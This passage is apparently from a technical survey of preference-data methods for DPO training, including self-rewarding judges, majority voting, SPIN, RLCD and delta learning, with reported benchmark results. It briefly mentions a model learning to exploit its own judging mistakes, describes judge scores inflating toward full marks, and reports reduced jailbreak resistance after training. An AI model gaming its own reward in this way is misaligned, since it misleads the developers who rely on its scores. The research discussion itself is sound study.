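If the writing improves faster than the judging, the model can learn to exploit its own mistakes as a judge. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) therefore trains both skills. In each round, a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct writes seven answers to each of 5,000 prompts and judges every answer 11 times. This material yields two sets of preference pairs:

- **Pairs of answers** come from the average scores, with a rule against length. Among the answers scoring close to the top, the shortest is chosen, and among those close to the bottom, the longest is rejected. If the scores run from 3.8 to 4.8 and the tolerance is 10% of that range, every answer with at least 4.7 counts as close to the top.
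- **Pairs of judgments** come from the answer whose scores varied most. The model compares its judgments of that answer two at a time, in both orders, and decides which one applies the scoring rules better. An Elo calculation ranks the judgments, and the best and worst form a pair.

The researchers compared this with self-rewarding training that used the same length rule:

| AlpacaEval 2 win rate, corrected for length | Self-rewarding | Meta-rewarding |
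|---|---|---|
| Before the first round | 25.5% | 25.5% |
| Round 1 | 26.9% | 27.9% |
| Round 2 | 30.4% | 32.7% |
| Round 3 | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| Round 4 | 35.5% | 39.4% |

Answers stayed at about 2,000 characters throughout, so the length rule worked. The evidence that judging improved is weaker. On pairs of answers from the original Llama model, that model's judgments matched GPT-4's in 56.0% of cases, and the meta-rewarded model's matched in 57.4% after four rounds. Most of meta-rewarding's lead also appeared in round 4, although the researchers trained the judging only in rounds 1 and 2.

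They stopped because the model's judging had begun to drift toward high scores. When comparing two judgments, the model preferred the one with the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. Training on those preferences raised the average score it gave an answer from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5. When almost every answer gets nearly full marks, it is hard to tell from the scores which one is better.

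### Reusing the implicit reward

A model that has been through DPO can also score answers by its implicit reward. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, used it to label new answers. Their method needs the current policy $\pi_t$, the model $\pi_{t-1}$ from which DPO trained it, and the original preference pairs:

1. **Sample.** The current policy writes 16 answers to each prompt.
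2. **Score.** Each answer gets its implicit reward minus a penalty for its length $|y|$ in characters:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_t(y \mid x)}{\pi_{t-1}(y \mid x)} - \alpha |y|$$

3. **Pair.** The highest-scoring answer is chosen and the lowest-scoring one rejected.
4. **Mix.** The new pairs are combined with original ones, in equal parts in the best-performing Zephyr setting.
5. **Train.** DPO produces $\pi_{t+1}$, with $\pi_t$ as the reference model. The next round scores answers by comparing these two.

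Without the penalty, the chosen answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. Chen and colleagues searched for the value of $\alpha$ that brought this difference closest to zero, and 0.023 reduced it to −21. They then compared the method with other ways of continuing from the same two models, both of which had already had DPO on UltraFeedback:

| AlpacaEval 2 win rate, corrected for length | Zephyr 7B | Llama 3 8B |
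|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12.7% | 18.2% |
| Two more rounds on the original pairs | 5.0% | 21.0% |
| Two rounds with the model as an explicit judge | 14.1% | 21.8% |
| One round with the implicit reward | 19.0% | 25.1% |
| Two rounds with the implicit reward | 20.7% | 27.6% |

The length penalty accounts for much of the gain. Without it, one round raised Zephyr's win rate only to 15.9%.

The implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o on 69.8% of 500 pairs of the model's own answers, while a separate reward model trained on the same data agreed on 62.4%. Swamy and colleagues found that a separate reward model did better on held-out preferences about summaries. The implicit reward may do better on text similar to what the policy writes, which is what it scores here.

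### Agreement among many answers

Self-judgment works poorly on difficult mathematics because models often cannot tell whether their own solutions are correct. *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization* (Prasad, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) replaces the model's judgment with an older observation that correct solutions all end in the same answer, while mistakes tend to differ.

Suppose a train leaves at 9:40 and arrives at 11:15, and the problem asks how many minutes the journey takes. The method takes the current model and a set of problems without answers, and works as follows:

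1. **Sample.** The model writes 16 solutions. Eleven end in 95, three in 85, one in 135 and one in 155.
2. **Filter.** The most common answer has 11 votes, more than the required half, so the problem stays in the dataset.
3. **Pair.** A random solution ending in 95 becomes the chosen one, and a solution with one of the rarest answers, say 135, becomes the rejected one.
4. **Weight.** The pair gets a weight equal to the difference in votes divided by the number of samples, $w = (11 - 1)/16 = 0.625$.
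5. **Train.** The model minimises the DPO loss plus an NLL term, both multiplied by the weight, and the result starts the next round.

A pair from a narrow vote therefore has less influence. On GSM8K, the weights raised accuracy after the first round from 58.5% to 61.0%.

Prasad and colleagues used eight samples per problem for mathematics and trained the base version of Llama 3 8B. The table shows its accuracy with one answer per problem on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of competition problems:

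| | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 41.2% | 14.5% |
| One round | 61.0% | 17.4% |
| Two rounds | 63.9% | 19.7% |
| Two rounds with pairs made from known answers | 64.3% | 20.3% |

Voting therefore worked almost as well as using known answers. Part of the large first gain on GSM8K may come from the base model learning how to set out a solution, and the experiment does not separate this effect from better reasoning.

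Raising the voting threshold improves the quality of the pairs but reduces their number. On MATH, requiring 10% of the votes left 6,700 pairs and gave an accuracy of 15.4% after one round. Requiring 50% left 1,800 pairs and raised accuracy to 17.4%. At 70%, fewer than 700 pairs remained and accuracy fell to 14.8%.

### When the majority is wrong

A snail at the bottom of a 10-metre well climbs 3 metres each day and slips back 2 metres each night. It gets out on day 8, because it starts that day at 7 metres and climbs out before it can slip back. A tempting shortcut, counting a net gain of 1 metre per day, gives 10. Suppose 10 of the model's 16 solutions say 10, five say 8 and one says 7. The wrong answer passes the threshold and gets a weight of $(10 - 1)/16 = 0.56$, almost as high as the correct answer to the train problem.

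The closed form for the best policy shows what repeated training does. Assume a reward of 1 for agreeing with the majority and 0 otherwise, a beta of 1, and a reference model that is reset to the current policy each round. The expected votes out of 16 are then:

| | Train: 95 (correct) | Snail: 10 (wrong) | Snail: 8 (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.0 | 10.0 | 5.0 |
| Round 1 | 13.7 | 13.1 | 2.4 |
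| Round 2 | 15.1 | 14.8 | 1.0 |
| Round 3 | 15.6 | 15.5 | 0.4 |

Agreement grows almost the same way on both problems, so it cannot be used to tell which one the model gets wrong. By round 3, the correct answer to the snail problem has nearly disappeared from the samples.

More samples do not help in such a case. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two sources of error. The sampled majority may differ from the answer the model gives most often, or that most frequent answer may itself be wrong. For a question with two possible answers, where the model is correct with probability $\rho$, the chance that $m$ samples miss its most frequent answer is at most

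$$\exp\left(-2m\left(\rho - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2\right)$$

If the model is correct 60% of the time, a majority vote over 15 samples is wrong about 21% of the time, and a vote over 65 samples is wrong about 5% of the time. If the model is correct 40% of the time, going from 15 to 65 samples raises the chance of a wrong label from 79% to 95%.

### How often errors become entrenched

Wang and colleagues trained five models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on the questions from six benchmarks, without the answers. Ordinary majority voting improved accuracy in 23 of the 30 combinations of model and benchmark, lowered it in four and made training collapse in three. Their version of online DPO, which updates the model more cautiously when the vote is split, improved accuracy in 27, lowered it in one and collapsed in two. Both of these collapses were on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition where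 the two models had initially solved less than 1% of the problems. In one of them, nearly all the labels were wrong from the start, and accuracy fell to zero while agreement among the samples rose towards 100%.

These benchmark totals can hide losses on individual problems. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tracked each problem while three models trained on majority votes with GRPO. The models could already solve 44.5% of the problems and continued to do so, learned to solve only 0.7%, and got worse on 21.6%.

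The damage depended heavily on the model. On 500 MATH problems, Llama 3.2 3B got worse on 53.8% and Qwen3 4B on only 0.8%. Llama's average accuracy still rose from 43.9% to 52.1%, because it became more reliable on problems where the majority answer was right. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also found that the majority answer is wrong much more often on harder questions.

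On the problems that Llama eventually got wrong, the correct answer had won about 58% of the early votes but won almost none in the last third of training. The winning answer changed often from one step to the next before it settled, which gave an early warning. Lin and colleagues used this warning to intervene without knowing the correct answers. They reduced the reward while the winner kept changing, gave a small reward to strong minority answers, and skipped many updates on contested problems that had settled. This cut the share of problems on which Llama got worse from 60.2% to 28.0%.

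### Where new information comes from

Most of these experiments use more outside information than their names suggest. Yuan and colleagues used human answers and rankings at the start, prompts written by another Llama model, and Claude 2 to decide which version of the model to keep. Chen and colleagues' implicit reward is learned from UltraFeedback, so it applies GPT-4's preferences to new answers. Prasad and colleagues trained without known answers but used known answers to a separate set of problems to set the voting threshold and decide when to stop.

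*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) studies a purer case, in which the reward for an answer is the model's own log-probability. If the current policy also serves as the reference model, the closed form becomes

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)\, \exp\left(\frac{\log \pi_t(y \mid x)}{\beta}\right) = \pi_t(y \mid x)^{1 + 1/\beta}$$

With a beta of 1, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them. If three answers start with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, they have 0.658, 0.237 and 0.105 after one round, and 0.866, 0.112 and 0.022 after two. The order of the answers never changes, so training makes the model give its most probable answer more consistently, which helps only if that answer is good.

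Explicit judging can do more than this, because a model may rank its answers differently when judging them than when writing them. If judging is easier than answering, as Swamy and colleagues argue for summaries, the model judges with knowledge that it does not yet use when it answers. Averaging also helps, because the average of 11 judgments with independent errors has less than a third of the random error of a single judgment. Voting similarly removes scattered mistakes.

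Learning from one problem may also help a model solve others. When Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B on MATH problems, it learned to solve about 90% of those where its initial majority vote was correct, and some where the vote was wrong.

But averaging cannot remove an error that all the judgments or samples share, and training on that error makes it more common. A small preference for long answers also grows, since each round trains on the longer answers that the previous round preferred. The samples also become less varied. In Prasad and colleagues' experiments, they agreed more after every round, until the model often produced no clearly worse answer to reject, and the researchers had to draw eight more samples at a higher temperature to find one. If every sample agrees, DPO has no pair to train on.

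### Scoring answers with a second model

A second model can supply outside information without acting as a judge. Gorbett and Shirazi (2026), in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, reward an answer according to how probable another model, $\pi_\phi$, finds its text:

$$r(x, y) = \frac{1}{|y|} \sum_t \log \pi_\phi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The second model only reads the answer, so it needs no scoring instructions and writes no verdict. Unlike voting, this method also works for requests with no single final answer. In their main experiments, Gorbett and Shirazi applied the score token by token and trained with GRPO. The average score could also rank answers for DPO, though they did not test this.

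Gorbett and Shirazi trained models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on UltraFeedback prompts, and two AI judges compared the results. Counting ties as half a win, a small Qwen model beat the version it started from 70.0% of the time when a larger Gemma model did the scoring, and 63.0% when Qwen scored its own text. Scoring with a network with random weights gave 55.8%, so some of the gain does not depend on what the scoring model has learned. Gorbett and Shirazi describe their method, which uses no preference labels, as matching DPO on an OLMo model, but it won only 44.0% of those comparisons.

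The score measures how expected an answer is, not whether it is true, so a common misconception can score well if the second model assigns it a high probability. The objective also favours less varied answers. Before division by length, the expected reward equals $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\phi) - H(\pi)$, where the entropy $H$ measures how varied the policy's answers are. Without a further penalty, the best policy would always give the answer that is most probable under the second model. Gorbett and Shirazi saw no such collapse, but they did not test long training runs.

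### How many rounds help

In the 2024 experiments, most of the benefit came within two to four rounds. Yuan and colleagues stopped after two rounds of DPO, while the model was still improving. In the meta-rewarding study, a fourth round of ordinary self-rewarding added only 0.6 points, after the third had added 4.5. Chen and colleagues saw no improvement beyond three rounds with the implicit reward. Prasad and colleagues gained 0.3 points on GSM8K and less than 0.1 on MATH from a third round of voting.

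New problems and known answers raised accuracy more than additional rounds on the same problems. When Prasad and colleagues trained on unlabelled questions from the GSM8K test in the third round, accuracy rose by 1.4 points instead of 0.3, although this also fitted the model to the test. When they used known answers where they had them and votes for the remaining problems, accuracy reached 66.6% after two rounds, compared with 63.9% for votes alone.

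## Pairs ordered by how the answers were produced

Voting and self-scoring both require comparing finished answers. A developer can skip that comparison by producing the two answers in ways that make one likely to be better, then labeling that one as preferred. For example, a demonstration from the SFT data is usually better than an answer from the model trained on it, and a large model's answer is usually better than a small model's. Some pairs will be in the wrong order, because the answer expected to be better sometimes isn't.

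### A demonstration against the model's own answer

After SFT, a model's answers are usually still worse than the demonstrations it was trained to imitate. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, turn this gap into preference pairs. Their method, SPIN, takes the SFT dataset and the model trained on it, and repeats three steps:

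1. The current model answers each prompt in the dataset.
2. The demonstration becomes the chosen answer and the model's own answer the rejected one.
3. DPO trains the model on these pairs, with the model from the start of the round as the reference. The result starts the next round.

One prompt is a question about how most commuters in Southampton travel. The demonstration mentions a lack of current data and suggests buses. The SFT model's answer instead contains invented statistics, including a claim that 55% of commuters drive. After one round of SPIN, the model's answer describes the transport options without percentages.

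Chen and colleagues started from the SFT version of Zephyr and used 50,000 prompts from its SFT data. Over four rounds of SPIN, the model's average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 63.16. The first round added 2.66 points, the second 1.32, and the last two about 1 point together. Extra passes of ordinary SFT added less than 1 point. After two rounds, the SPIN model outscored the version of Zephyr trained with DPO on about 62,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4.

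Chen and colleagues describe the demonstrations as human data, but these dialogues came from OpenAI's models. The experiment therefore shows that a small model can still learn from a stronger model's text after imitating it once, but it does not test SPIN on answers written by people.

The training signal disappears once the model writes exactly like the demonstrations. The chosen and rejected answers are then two draws from the same distribution, so any two texts appear equally often in either order. If the margin is $u$ in one order, it is $-u$ in the other, and the two losses add up to

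$$-\log \sigma(u) - \log \sigma(-u)$$

This sum is smallest at $u = 0$, the margin of every pair when the model is unchanged, so any change would raise the average loss. Chen and colleagues prove this, and also prove that if the two distributions differ, training with a suitable beta can still lower the loss.

They also derive the result of a perfectly optimised round, where $p_{\mathrm{data}}$ is the distribution of the demonstrations:

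$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x) \left(\frac{p_{\mathrm{data}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, and the demonstrations give the first one 80% of the time but the model only 50%. With a beta of 2, the model's share rises to 66.7% after one round, then to 73.9% and 77.1%. The shrinking gains resemble those on the benchmarks. (With a beta below 0.5, the formula overshoots the target by more in each round, so it describes steady convergence only for larger values.)

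The demonstrations therefore limit how good the model can become, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. If a model already writes better answers than its demonstrators, SPIN makes it worse, because the better answer in each pair is the rejected one.

### One model under two instructions

A model can also write both answers itself, one under a good instruction and one under a bad one. Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) did this in *RLCD* (reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation), giving each instruction as a few words in parentheses in the prompt. To train a harmless assistant, they had the model continue a conversation once with a harmless response and once with a harmful one, then labelled the first as better. They kept the two prompts otherwise as similar as possible so that the answers would differ mainly in harmlessness.

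Two answers sampled from the same prompt often differ too little for a judge to label them reliably. In one conversation, a user wanted to ruin someone's reputation. Both sampled answers helped, and the judge gave one only a 58% chance of being better. When the two answers were produced under contrasting instructions, one warned that the claim about the person was probably false and could have serious consequences, while the other encouraged the user to make it.

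Yang and colleagues generated the pairs with LLaMA models of 7 or 30 billion parameters. They then trained a preference model on the pairs and used PPO to train LLaMA 7B, so these results are not for DPO, though DPO could use the same pairs. GPT-4 compared the trained models on 1,000 examples per task. The table shows how often it preferred the model trained with labels from the instructions:

| Compared with | Model that made the pairs | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Story outlines |
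|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary samples, labelled by a judge | 7B | 84.8% | 85.4% | 78.5% |
| Ordinary samples, labelled by a judge | 30B | 60.3% | 47.8% | 35.9% |
| The same contrasting answers, labelled by a judge | 7B | 86.0% | 86.3% | 88.8% |
| The same contrasting answers, labelled by a judge | 30B | 54.6% | 47.3% | 36.4% |

The last two rows are the most informative because they differ only in their labels. The 7-billion-parameter model could write a better and a worse answer on request, but it was poor at telling them apart afterwards. The larger model was a much better judge, and GPT-4 clearly preferred the story outlines produced by training on the larger model's labels. Human raters compared the methods in the first two rows and on average never preferred the judge-labelled version, even at 30 billion parameters.

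A good instruction does not guarantee a better answer, since the model may misinterpret it or happen to write a poor response. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) therefore adds a score from the model itself to check each pair. It also trains with DPO instead of PPO.

### A weak model against a weaker one

SPIN needs good demonstrations, and RLCD needs a trait that an instruction can switch on and off. Delta learning needs only two models of different ability. Geng and colleagues proposed in July 2025 that a preference pair can improve a model even if both answers are worse than its own. The model can learn from the difference between the answers how to improve, and its own answers can become better than both.

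They first tested this on UltraFeedback, after removing all answers from models rated close to or above Llama 3.2 3B. GPT-4's original scores still determined which of the remaining answers was chosen. They then trained two Llama models, either to imitate the chosen answers or to prefer them to the rejected ones:

| Average of eight benchmarks | Before | SFT on chosen answers | DPO on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
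| Llama 3.2 3B | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

Imitation pulled both models down towards the weaker answers, while DPO improved them slightly.

The experiment in which Llama 3.2 3B learned to turn almost every word into a bold heading isolates the effect. Its controls show that the result depended on the order of the answers:

| Training | Average number of headings |
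|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on answers with three headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, three preferred to two | 81.1 |
| DPO, two preferred to three | 1.1 |
| DPO, three preferred to three | 6.1 |

SFT moved the model towards using three headings, as its examples did. The DPO pairs favoured more headings but didn't show how many were enough. For the same reason, delta learning can make a model better than its teachers.

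Geng and colleagues next replaced the judge's labels with model size. Training Llama 3.1 8B to prefer its own answers to those of Llama 3.2 3B raised its average score from 63.9 to 64.3. Reversing the labels lowered it to 63.2, and training the model to imitate its own answers lowered it to 62.7. The gain is small, but the chosen answers were no better than what the model could already write.

### Matching Tulu 3 without a judge

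The larger test started from the SFT version of Tulu 3 8B and used the prompts from Tulu 3's preference data, for which GPT-4o had judged answers from many models. Geng and colleagues replaced those answers with pairs from two small models and always chose the larger model's answer:

| Preference data | Average of 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 |
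| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 |
| Original Tulu 3 pairs | 63.0 |

Generating the answers with the 3-billion-parameter model took about 6% of the original computation. Both top results are the best of several runs with different random seeds, so the 0.4-point lead means little, but matching the original data is still impressive. OLMo 2 7B reached 55.0 with the same Qwen pair, compared with 54.8 with its original preference data.

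The size labels agreed with GPT-4o on 80.5% of the Qwen 3B and 1.5B pairs. Training on GPT-4o's labels for the same answers gave an average of 62.9, slightly less than the 63.4 with size labels.

Qwen 2.5 3B had about the same average as the student but scored 63.1 on MATH, where the student scored only 31.2, so the student's rise to 42.6 on that test may be partly ordinary learning from a better teacher. Instruction following is a clearer case of a student surpassing its teacher. On IFEval, which checks whether answers satisfy exact instructions, the teacher scored 64.0, while the student went from 71.3 to 78.6. The smallest Qwen pair also raised the student's GSM8K score from 76.0 to 79.8, although the better of its two teachers scored only 66.2.

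Geng and colleagues tested how large the difference in quality between the answers must be by pairing seven Qwen 2.5 models in all 21 possible ways. GPT-4o scored a sample of the answers from 1 to 5. The student improved more as the gap between the two models' average scores grew to about 0.55 points, after which the gains levelled off. The student improved less when the chosen answers were much worse than its own, but chosen answers much better than its own added little.

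Two of the 21 pairs, 72B over 32B and 72B over 14B, made the student worse. The chosen and rejected answers both became less probable during training. Geng and colleagues suspect that this likelihood displacement is especially harmful when even the rejected answers are much better than the student's, because DPO then discourages good behaviour.

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues instead that the quality of the chosen answers fundamentally limits DPO. On this account, a wider gap between chosen and rejected answers helps mainly because it tends to come with better chosen answers. The results with very weak teachers support part of this argument, but they show that the student can exceed the chosen answers on individual skills.

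### Reasoning models and wrong answers

Delta learning also works for long mathematical solutions. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model to prefer solutions from s1-7B to those from s1-3B, without checking whether any were correct. The model improved about as much as it did when trained on DeepSeek-R1 solutions whose answers had been checked, with correct solutions preferred to incorrect ones. Training the model to imitate s1-7B made it worse.

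Replacing s1-7B with stronger models hardly changed the student's mathematics results but improved its scores in science and coding. An AI judge rated, on a five-point scale, how well each step of a solution followed from the previous one. The average rating difference between chosen and rejected solutions grew from 0.96 with s1-7B to 2.0 with s1-32B. Training on the 5,000 pairs with the largest rating differences worked at least as well as training on all 16,500.

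In a further experiment, Lee and colleagues took solutions from a single 4-billion-parameter model and made four sets of pairs, one for each combination of correct and incorrect final answers. Training on any of the four raised the student's average on mathematics, from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%. Preferring correct solutions to incorrect ones worked best, but the reverse also helped, which makes it harder to say what the student learns. The researchers conclude that much of the signal lies in the quality of the reasoning rather than the final answer. Part of the gain may instead come from DPO training on such solutions regardless of their order. In Geng and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, reversing the labels lowered the average.

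### Why the difference between weak teachers can help

Geng and colleagues prove that delta learning can work in logistic regression, where a classifier multiplies each input variable by a weight and adds up the results. The inputs $x$ are random vectors, and the correct label is 1 when $\langle \theta^*, x \rangle \ge 0$, where $\theta^*$ is the ideal set of weights. A classifier's accuracy depends only on the angle between its weights and $\theta^*$. The cosine of that angle, $\alpha$, is 1 for a perfectly accurate classifier and 0 for one that does no better than chance.

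Two teachers, $\theta_c$ and $\theta_r$, label each input, and the first is more accurate. Training makes the student more likely to give the first teacher's label and less likely to give the second's. If the teachers agree, the two effects cancel. On average, training moves the student's weights in the direction

$$v = \frac{\theta_c}{\lVert \theta_c \rVert} - \frac{\theta_r}{\lVert \theta_r \rVert}$$

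The part of $v$ that points along $\theta^*$ has length $\alpha_c - \alpha_r$. This is positive whenever the first teacher is better, even if the student is better than both. The rest of $v$ comes from the teachers' errors. With $\alpha_0$ for the student's cosine, training initially improves the student if

$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0\, \langle e_0, e_c - e_r \rangle$$

where $e_0$, $e_c$ and $e_r$ are the parts of the student's and teachers' normalised weights at right angles to $\theta^*$. The right-hand side is large only if the difference between the teachers' errors resembles the student's own errors. With many input variables this is unlikely, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular. For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, Geng and colleagues show that at least 90% of random teacher pairs help once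 there are more than 2,000 variables.

The improvement can be tiny, however. The same geometry gives the following results for this student, depending on whether the teachers share their errors:

| Teachers' errors | Student before training | Best accuracy during training |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to each other and to the student's | 80% | 80.2% |
| In the same direction, but unrelated to the student's | 80% | 87.4% |

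Shared errors help because subtracting one teacher from the other removes most of them, which may be one advantage of using two models from the same family. Training also has to stop in time. In the first case, the student's accuracy would otherwise eventually fall to 57%, below that of either teacher, because the simplified loss in the proof keeps pushing the student in the same direction.

### Delta learning in Olmo 3

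In December 2025, the Allen Institute reported using delta learning to train its Olmo 3 reasoning models. Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen answers and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected ones. Training the SFT model further to imitate the chosen answers made it worse, but DPO on the pairs improved it, as in Geng and colleagues' smaller experiments.

At 32 billion parameters, DPO raised the AIME 2025 score from 66.2 to 70.7 but lowered the IFEval score from 83.9 to 80.6. Reinforcement learning then improved scores more when it started from the DPO model than from the SFT model.

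Olmo 3 still used some judge labels. According to Curci and colleagues, its developers found that size labels and judge labels provided complementary signals and that neither was strictly better.

### When the source is easier to recognise than the quality

In October 2026, Curci and colleagues challenged the idea that a single pair of models can replace a large pool. If the same model writes every chosen answer, DPO can lower its loss by learning to recognise that model's habits instead of learning what makes an answer good.

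Suppose the larger model uses bullet points in 90% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%. We can try to identify the chosen answer from bullet points alone, and guess when both answers have them or neither does:

| Bullet points in | Share of pairs | Correct guesses, as a share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer only | 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Rejected answer only | 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 | 0 |
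| Both or neither | 0.34 | 0.17 |

The total is 0.80. In general, if the two models show a feature at rates $p_c$ and $p_r$, and write their answers independently, the feature predicts the label with accuracy

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{|p_c - p_r|}{2}$$

The number of pairs does not appear in this formula, so a larger dataset from the same two models has the same problem. Comparing overall rates can also miss the problem. If the larger model uses more bullet points in mathematics answers but fewer in letters, the differences may cancel across the dataset, but the policy can still exploit each one separately.

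With several pairs of models, the formula uses the average difference between the rates. If one pair has a difference of 0.6 and another −0.4, and each supplies half the data, the average is 0.1 and the accuracy falls from 0.80 to 0.55. Combining data from several pairs does not remove traits that better models generally share, such as writing longer answers.

Curci and colleagues tested this with the preference data for OLMo 2 1B, which contains answers from many models ranked by an AI judge. They kept the prompts and replaced the answers with those of a single pair, then trained the model's SFT version:

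| Source of the answers | Change in the average of four benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Original pool with a judge | +4.80 |
| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B | +0.67 |
| Qwen3 4B over 0.6B | +0.46 |
| OLMo 2 32B over 1B | −0.44 |
| Gemma 2 27B over 9B | −0.53 |
| OLMo 2 7B over 1B | −0.88 |
| Average of the five single pairs | −0.14 |

Training on the original data also beat training on the Qwen3 4B and 0.6B pair for all six other models, which came from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Aya families.

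The training records are consistent with this explanation. Policies trained on single pairs ranked more of their training pairs correctly than policies trained on the original data, a difference of about 27%, but did worse on the benchmarks. Length was an obvious clue in the Qwen3 4B and 0.6B data, where the chosen answer was typically 510 characters longer than the rejected one. The two answers in the OLMo 2 pairs were almost the same length, so length cannot be the only cause.

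The models could also be told apart by their formatting. Curci and colleagues trained a simple classifier on features such as bold text, lists and mathematical notation in answers to GSM8K problems. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation, it scored 0.83 for one OLMo 2 pair and 1.00 for another pair of models. They did not remove these features and train again, so they have not shown directly that formatting caused the poor results.

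The comparison with the original data also changes two things at once, the number of models and the use of a judge. To separate them, Curci and colleagues collected answers from nine models and sorted the models into three tiers by their benchmark scores. An answer from a higher tier always beat one from a lower tier, without a judge:

| Average gain of the trained model | Single pairs | Nine models, no judge | Original pool with a judge |
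|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | +0.55 | +1.45 | +3.18 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +0.82 | +2.00 | +3.83 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | +0.15 | +0.54 | +2.64 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.14 | +0.06 | +0.52 |

Greater variety closed between 16% and 39% of the gap for the first three models and none of it for Mistral. The rest of the gap may come from the judge, which can detect when a usually weaker model has written the better answer, or from differences in the answers themselves.

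### What could reconcile the results

The rejected answers may have been too good for some of Curci and colleagues' students. OLMo 2 1B solved 51.9% of GSM8K problems before preference training. The rejected answers came from OLMo 2 1B Instruct, the finished version of the same model, in two of the pairs and from Gemma 2 9B in another. Those models solved 67.5% and 79.5%. All three pairs lowered the student's average, while the two with Qwen3 0.6B as the rejected model raised it slightly. This resembles the failure of 72B over 32B in Geng and colleagues' experiments. But the strength of the rejected model cannot explain every result, because OLMo 2 32B over 1B was the best of the five pairs for Qwen2 1.5B, which also started well below the rejected model on GSM8K.

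The length clue may also have differed. In Geng and colleagues' best dataset, the chosen answers averaged 709 tokens and the rejected ones 777, partly because the smaller model sometimes repeated itself until it reached the length limit. Curci and colleagues discarded answers that reached the limit, and in their Qwen3 data the chosen answer was usually the longer one. The same could be true of Geng and colleagues' data, because a few very long rejected answers could raise the rejected average even if the chosen answer was longer in most pairs.

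Model size and tuning may also matter. Geng and colleagues' main students had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and Olmo 3 reached 32 billion, whereas the student with the largest gap in Curci and colleagues' experiments had only 1 billion. Training on single-pair data was also very sensitive to the learning rate. A rate of 1e-6 often caused severe damage, so Curci and colleagues searched lower values in later experiments, but some earlier comparisons used the original range. Geng and colleagues searched down to 5e-8, and also tuned the amount of data and the random seed for their best result. Training OLMo 2 1B on their Qwen 2.5 pairs with equally careful tuning would help separate these explanations.

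Combining several pairs is not automatically better than using one. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, trained Qwen3 8B on pairs from different model families. Training on all the data together gave worse results than the best single pair, and training on one dataset after another left the model worse than before. They had more success training a separate LoRA add-on for each pair and then merging the add-ons:

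| Average gain for Qwen3 8B | Best single pair | Merged add-ons |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and reasoning, three pairs | +4.7 | +6.8 |
| Answering questions by searching, four pairs | +3.0 | +7.3 |

All the teachers performed worse than Qwen3 8B, so the single-pair gains are further evidence that delta learning can work with a capable student. Sun and colleagues attribute the additional improvement to complementary skills from different pairs. Merging might also dilute the habits of individual teachers, which would fit Curci and colleagues' account.

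On the search tasks, DPO reduced the share of correctly formatted answers from 97% to 83%. Sun and colleagues therefore switched to ORPO, a preference loss with an imitation term, and the share returned to 97%.

### Supervising a model stronger than its teachers

Geng and colleagues suggest that weak pairs of human-level answers might eventually help train models beyond human ability. Their experiments support the basic idea, because students improved on skills where they were already better than both teachers. But the students were only moderately stronger than the teachers, and the researchers could measure the improvement with ordinary benchmarks.

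Someone still has to know which teacher is better. Model size worked as a label because tests with known answers had already shown that larger models in these families usually perform better. When Curci and colleagues mixed families, size was no longer reliable, so they had to rank the models by benchmark scores. For a task that nobody can grade, the order of the teachers would be an assumption. Assuming an order requires less than having a correct answer to every problem, but a mistake in the order would affect the whole dataset.

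A teacher that is better on average can still be worse at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. On three tests of this resistance, Qwen 2.5 3B, the larger teacher, averaged 57.6, while Qwen 2.5 1.5B averaged 71.1. After learning to prefer the larger teacher's answers, Tulu 3 8B fell from 90.1 to 74.7. Training on the original Tulu 3 preference data also lowered its score, to 79.1, so ranking the larger teacher higher probably accounts for only part of the drop. Geng and colleagues could detect the drop because tests for jailbreaks exist, but a similar decline in a skill that people cannot assess could go unnoticed.

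## Labels from checks on correctness, facts and measurements

Larger models usually write better answers than smaller ones, but ranking answers by model size puts some pairs in the wrong order. For some tasks, a developer can check each answer instead. A program can compare a mathematical result with the known one or run code against tests, a fact-checking system can look up the claims in a biography, and a laboratory can measure a protein's stability.

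### Solutions with a known final answer

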